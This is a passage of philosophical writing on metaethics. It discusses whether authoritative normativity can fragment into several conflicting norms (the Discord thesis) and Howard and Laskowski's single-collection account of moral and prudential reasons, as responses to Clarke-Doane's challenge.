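McPherson's answer to the symmetry assumed that authoritative oughts can't conflict, but he has since questioned this. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) consider a thesis they call Discord, which holds that several notions are equally good candidates for what we mean by "authoritative" and that the norms they pick out can conflict. They don't endorse Discord, but they think philosophers have overlooked it.

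McPherson explains the authoritative ought by its role in cases like Sticky Situation, where morality and prudence conflict. You want to choose, but not arbitrarily, as you would by tossing a coin. On this account, you authoritatively ought to do whatever you must do to choose non-arbitrarily. But "arbitrary" is vague, and each way of making it precise gives a slightly different ought. Other philosophers explain an activity's norms by its aim or by our inability to escape it, which gives further candidates for the authoritative ought.

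Norms also have authority in parts of life other than choosing. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy person for his organs. A consequentialist and her opponent might agree that the world would be better if the surgeon did it, but disagree about whether he ought to. So settling what is best overall differs from settling what to do. Or suppose your boss is bigoted, vindictive and good at noticing what people feel. Indignation is the fitting response to his bigotry, but he will make your life miserable if you feel it, so perhaps you ought to avoid feeling it. Assessments of what is best and what is fitting, like assessments of what one ought to do, seem to have more authority than the rules a child makes up for his treehouse.

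If Discord is true, a modest version of Clarke-Doane's conclusion follows, because in some cases it will be an open question which authoritative norm to go by. One could still decide what to do when all the authoritative norms agree. If there were instead countless norms with no authority, they would never all agree, because some would always forbid what others require.

The examples with different roles seem less threatening than the vagueness of "arbitrary". A person can think that indignation fits her boss's conduct and that she had better not feel it, and still have no doubt about what to do, because the two norms concern different questions. But if several equally good versions of the *deliberative* ought differed on whether to kill the one to save the five, she would have nothing else to settle the question.

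Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, doubt that we need the notion of authority. They trace it to a picture on which morality and prudence are standpoints, and from each standpoint all considerations count but some count more. If the standpoints conflict, we seem to need a higher one to settle the conflict. Howard and Laskowski prefer a picture on which moral and prudential reasons belong to a single collection. On this picture there is no higher standpoint, and what you ought to do in Sticky Situation depends on the balance of everything in the collection.

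An obvious objection is that the collection would then include reasons of etiquette, which seem too different from moral ones to go on the same scale. Howard and Laskowski answer that the difference may be only one of amount, as it is between winning the lottery, which changes your life, and winning at bingo, which doesn't. They also point out that until the late eighteenth century water seemed to many people too different from other things to be a compound. Some codes give most of us no reasons at all. They say that only a mafioso who accepts the mafia's code has reasons that come from it, and that his moral reasons will usually defeat those.

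This may well be the simplest account of Sticky Situation, but it doesn't answer Clarke-Doane. Someone who has weighed all her reasons can still learn that her reasons-twin favour the opposite course. Howard and Laskowski can say that reasons-twin aren't reasons and so aren't to be weighed. McPherson said much the same about properties that are only authoritative-twin. Whether or not we keep the word "authority", a realist who wants more than mere realism has to explain why reasons, rather than their twins, are the things to weigh.
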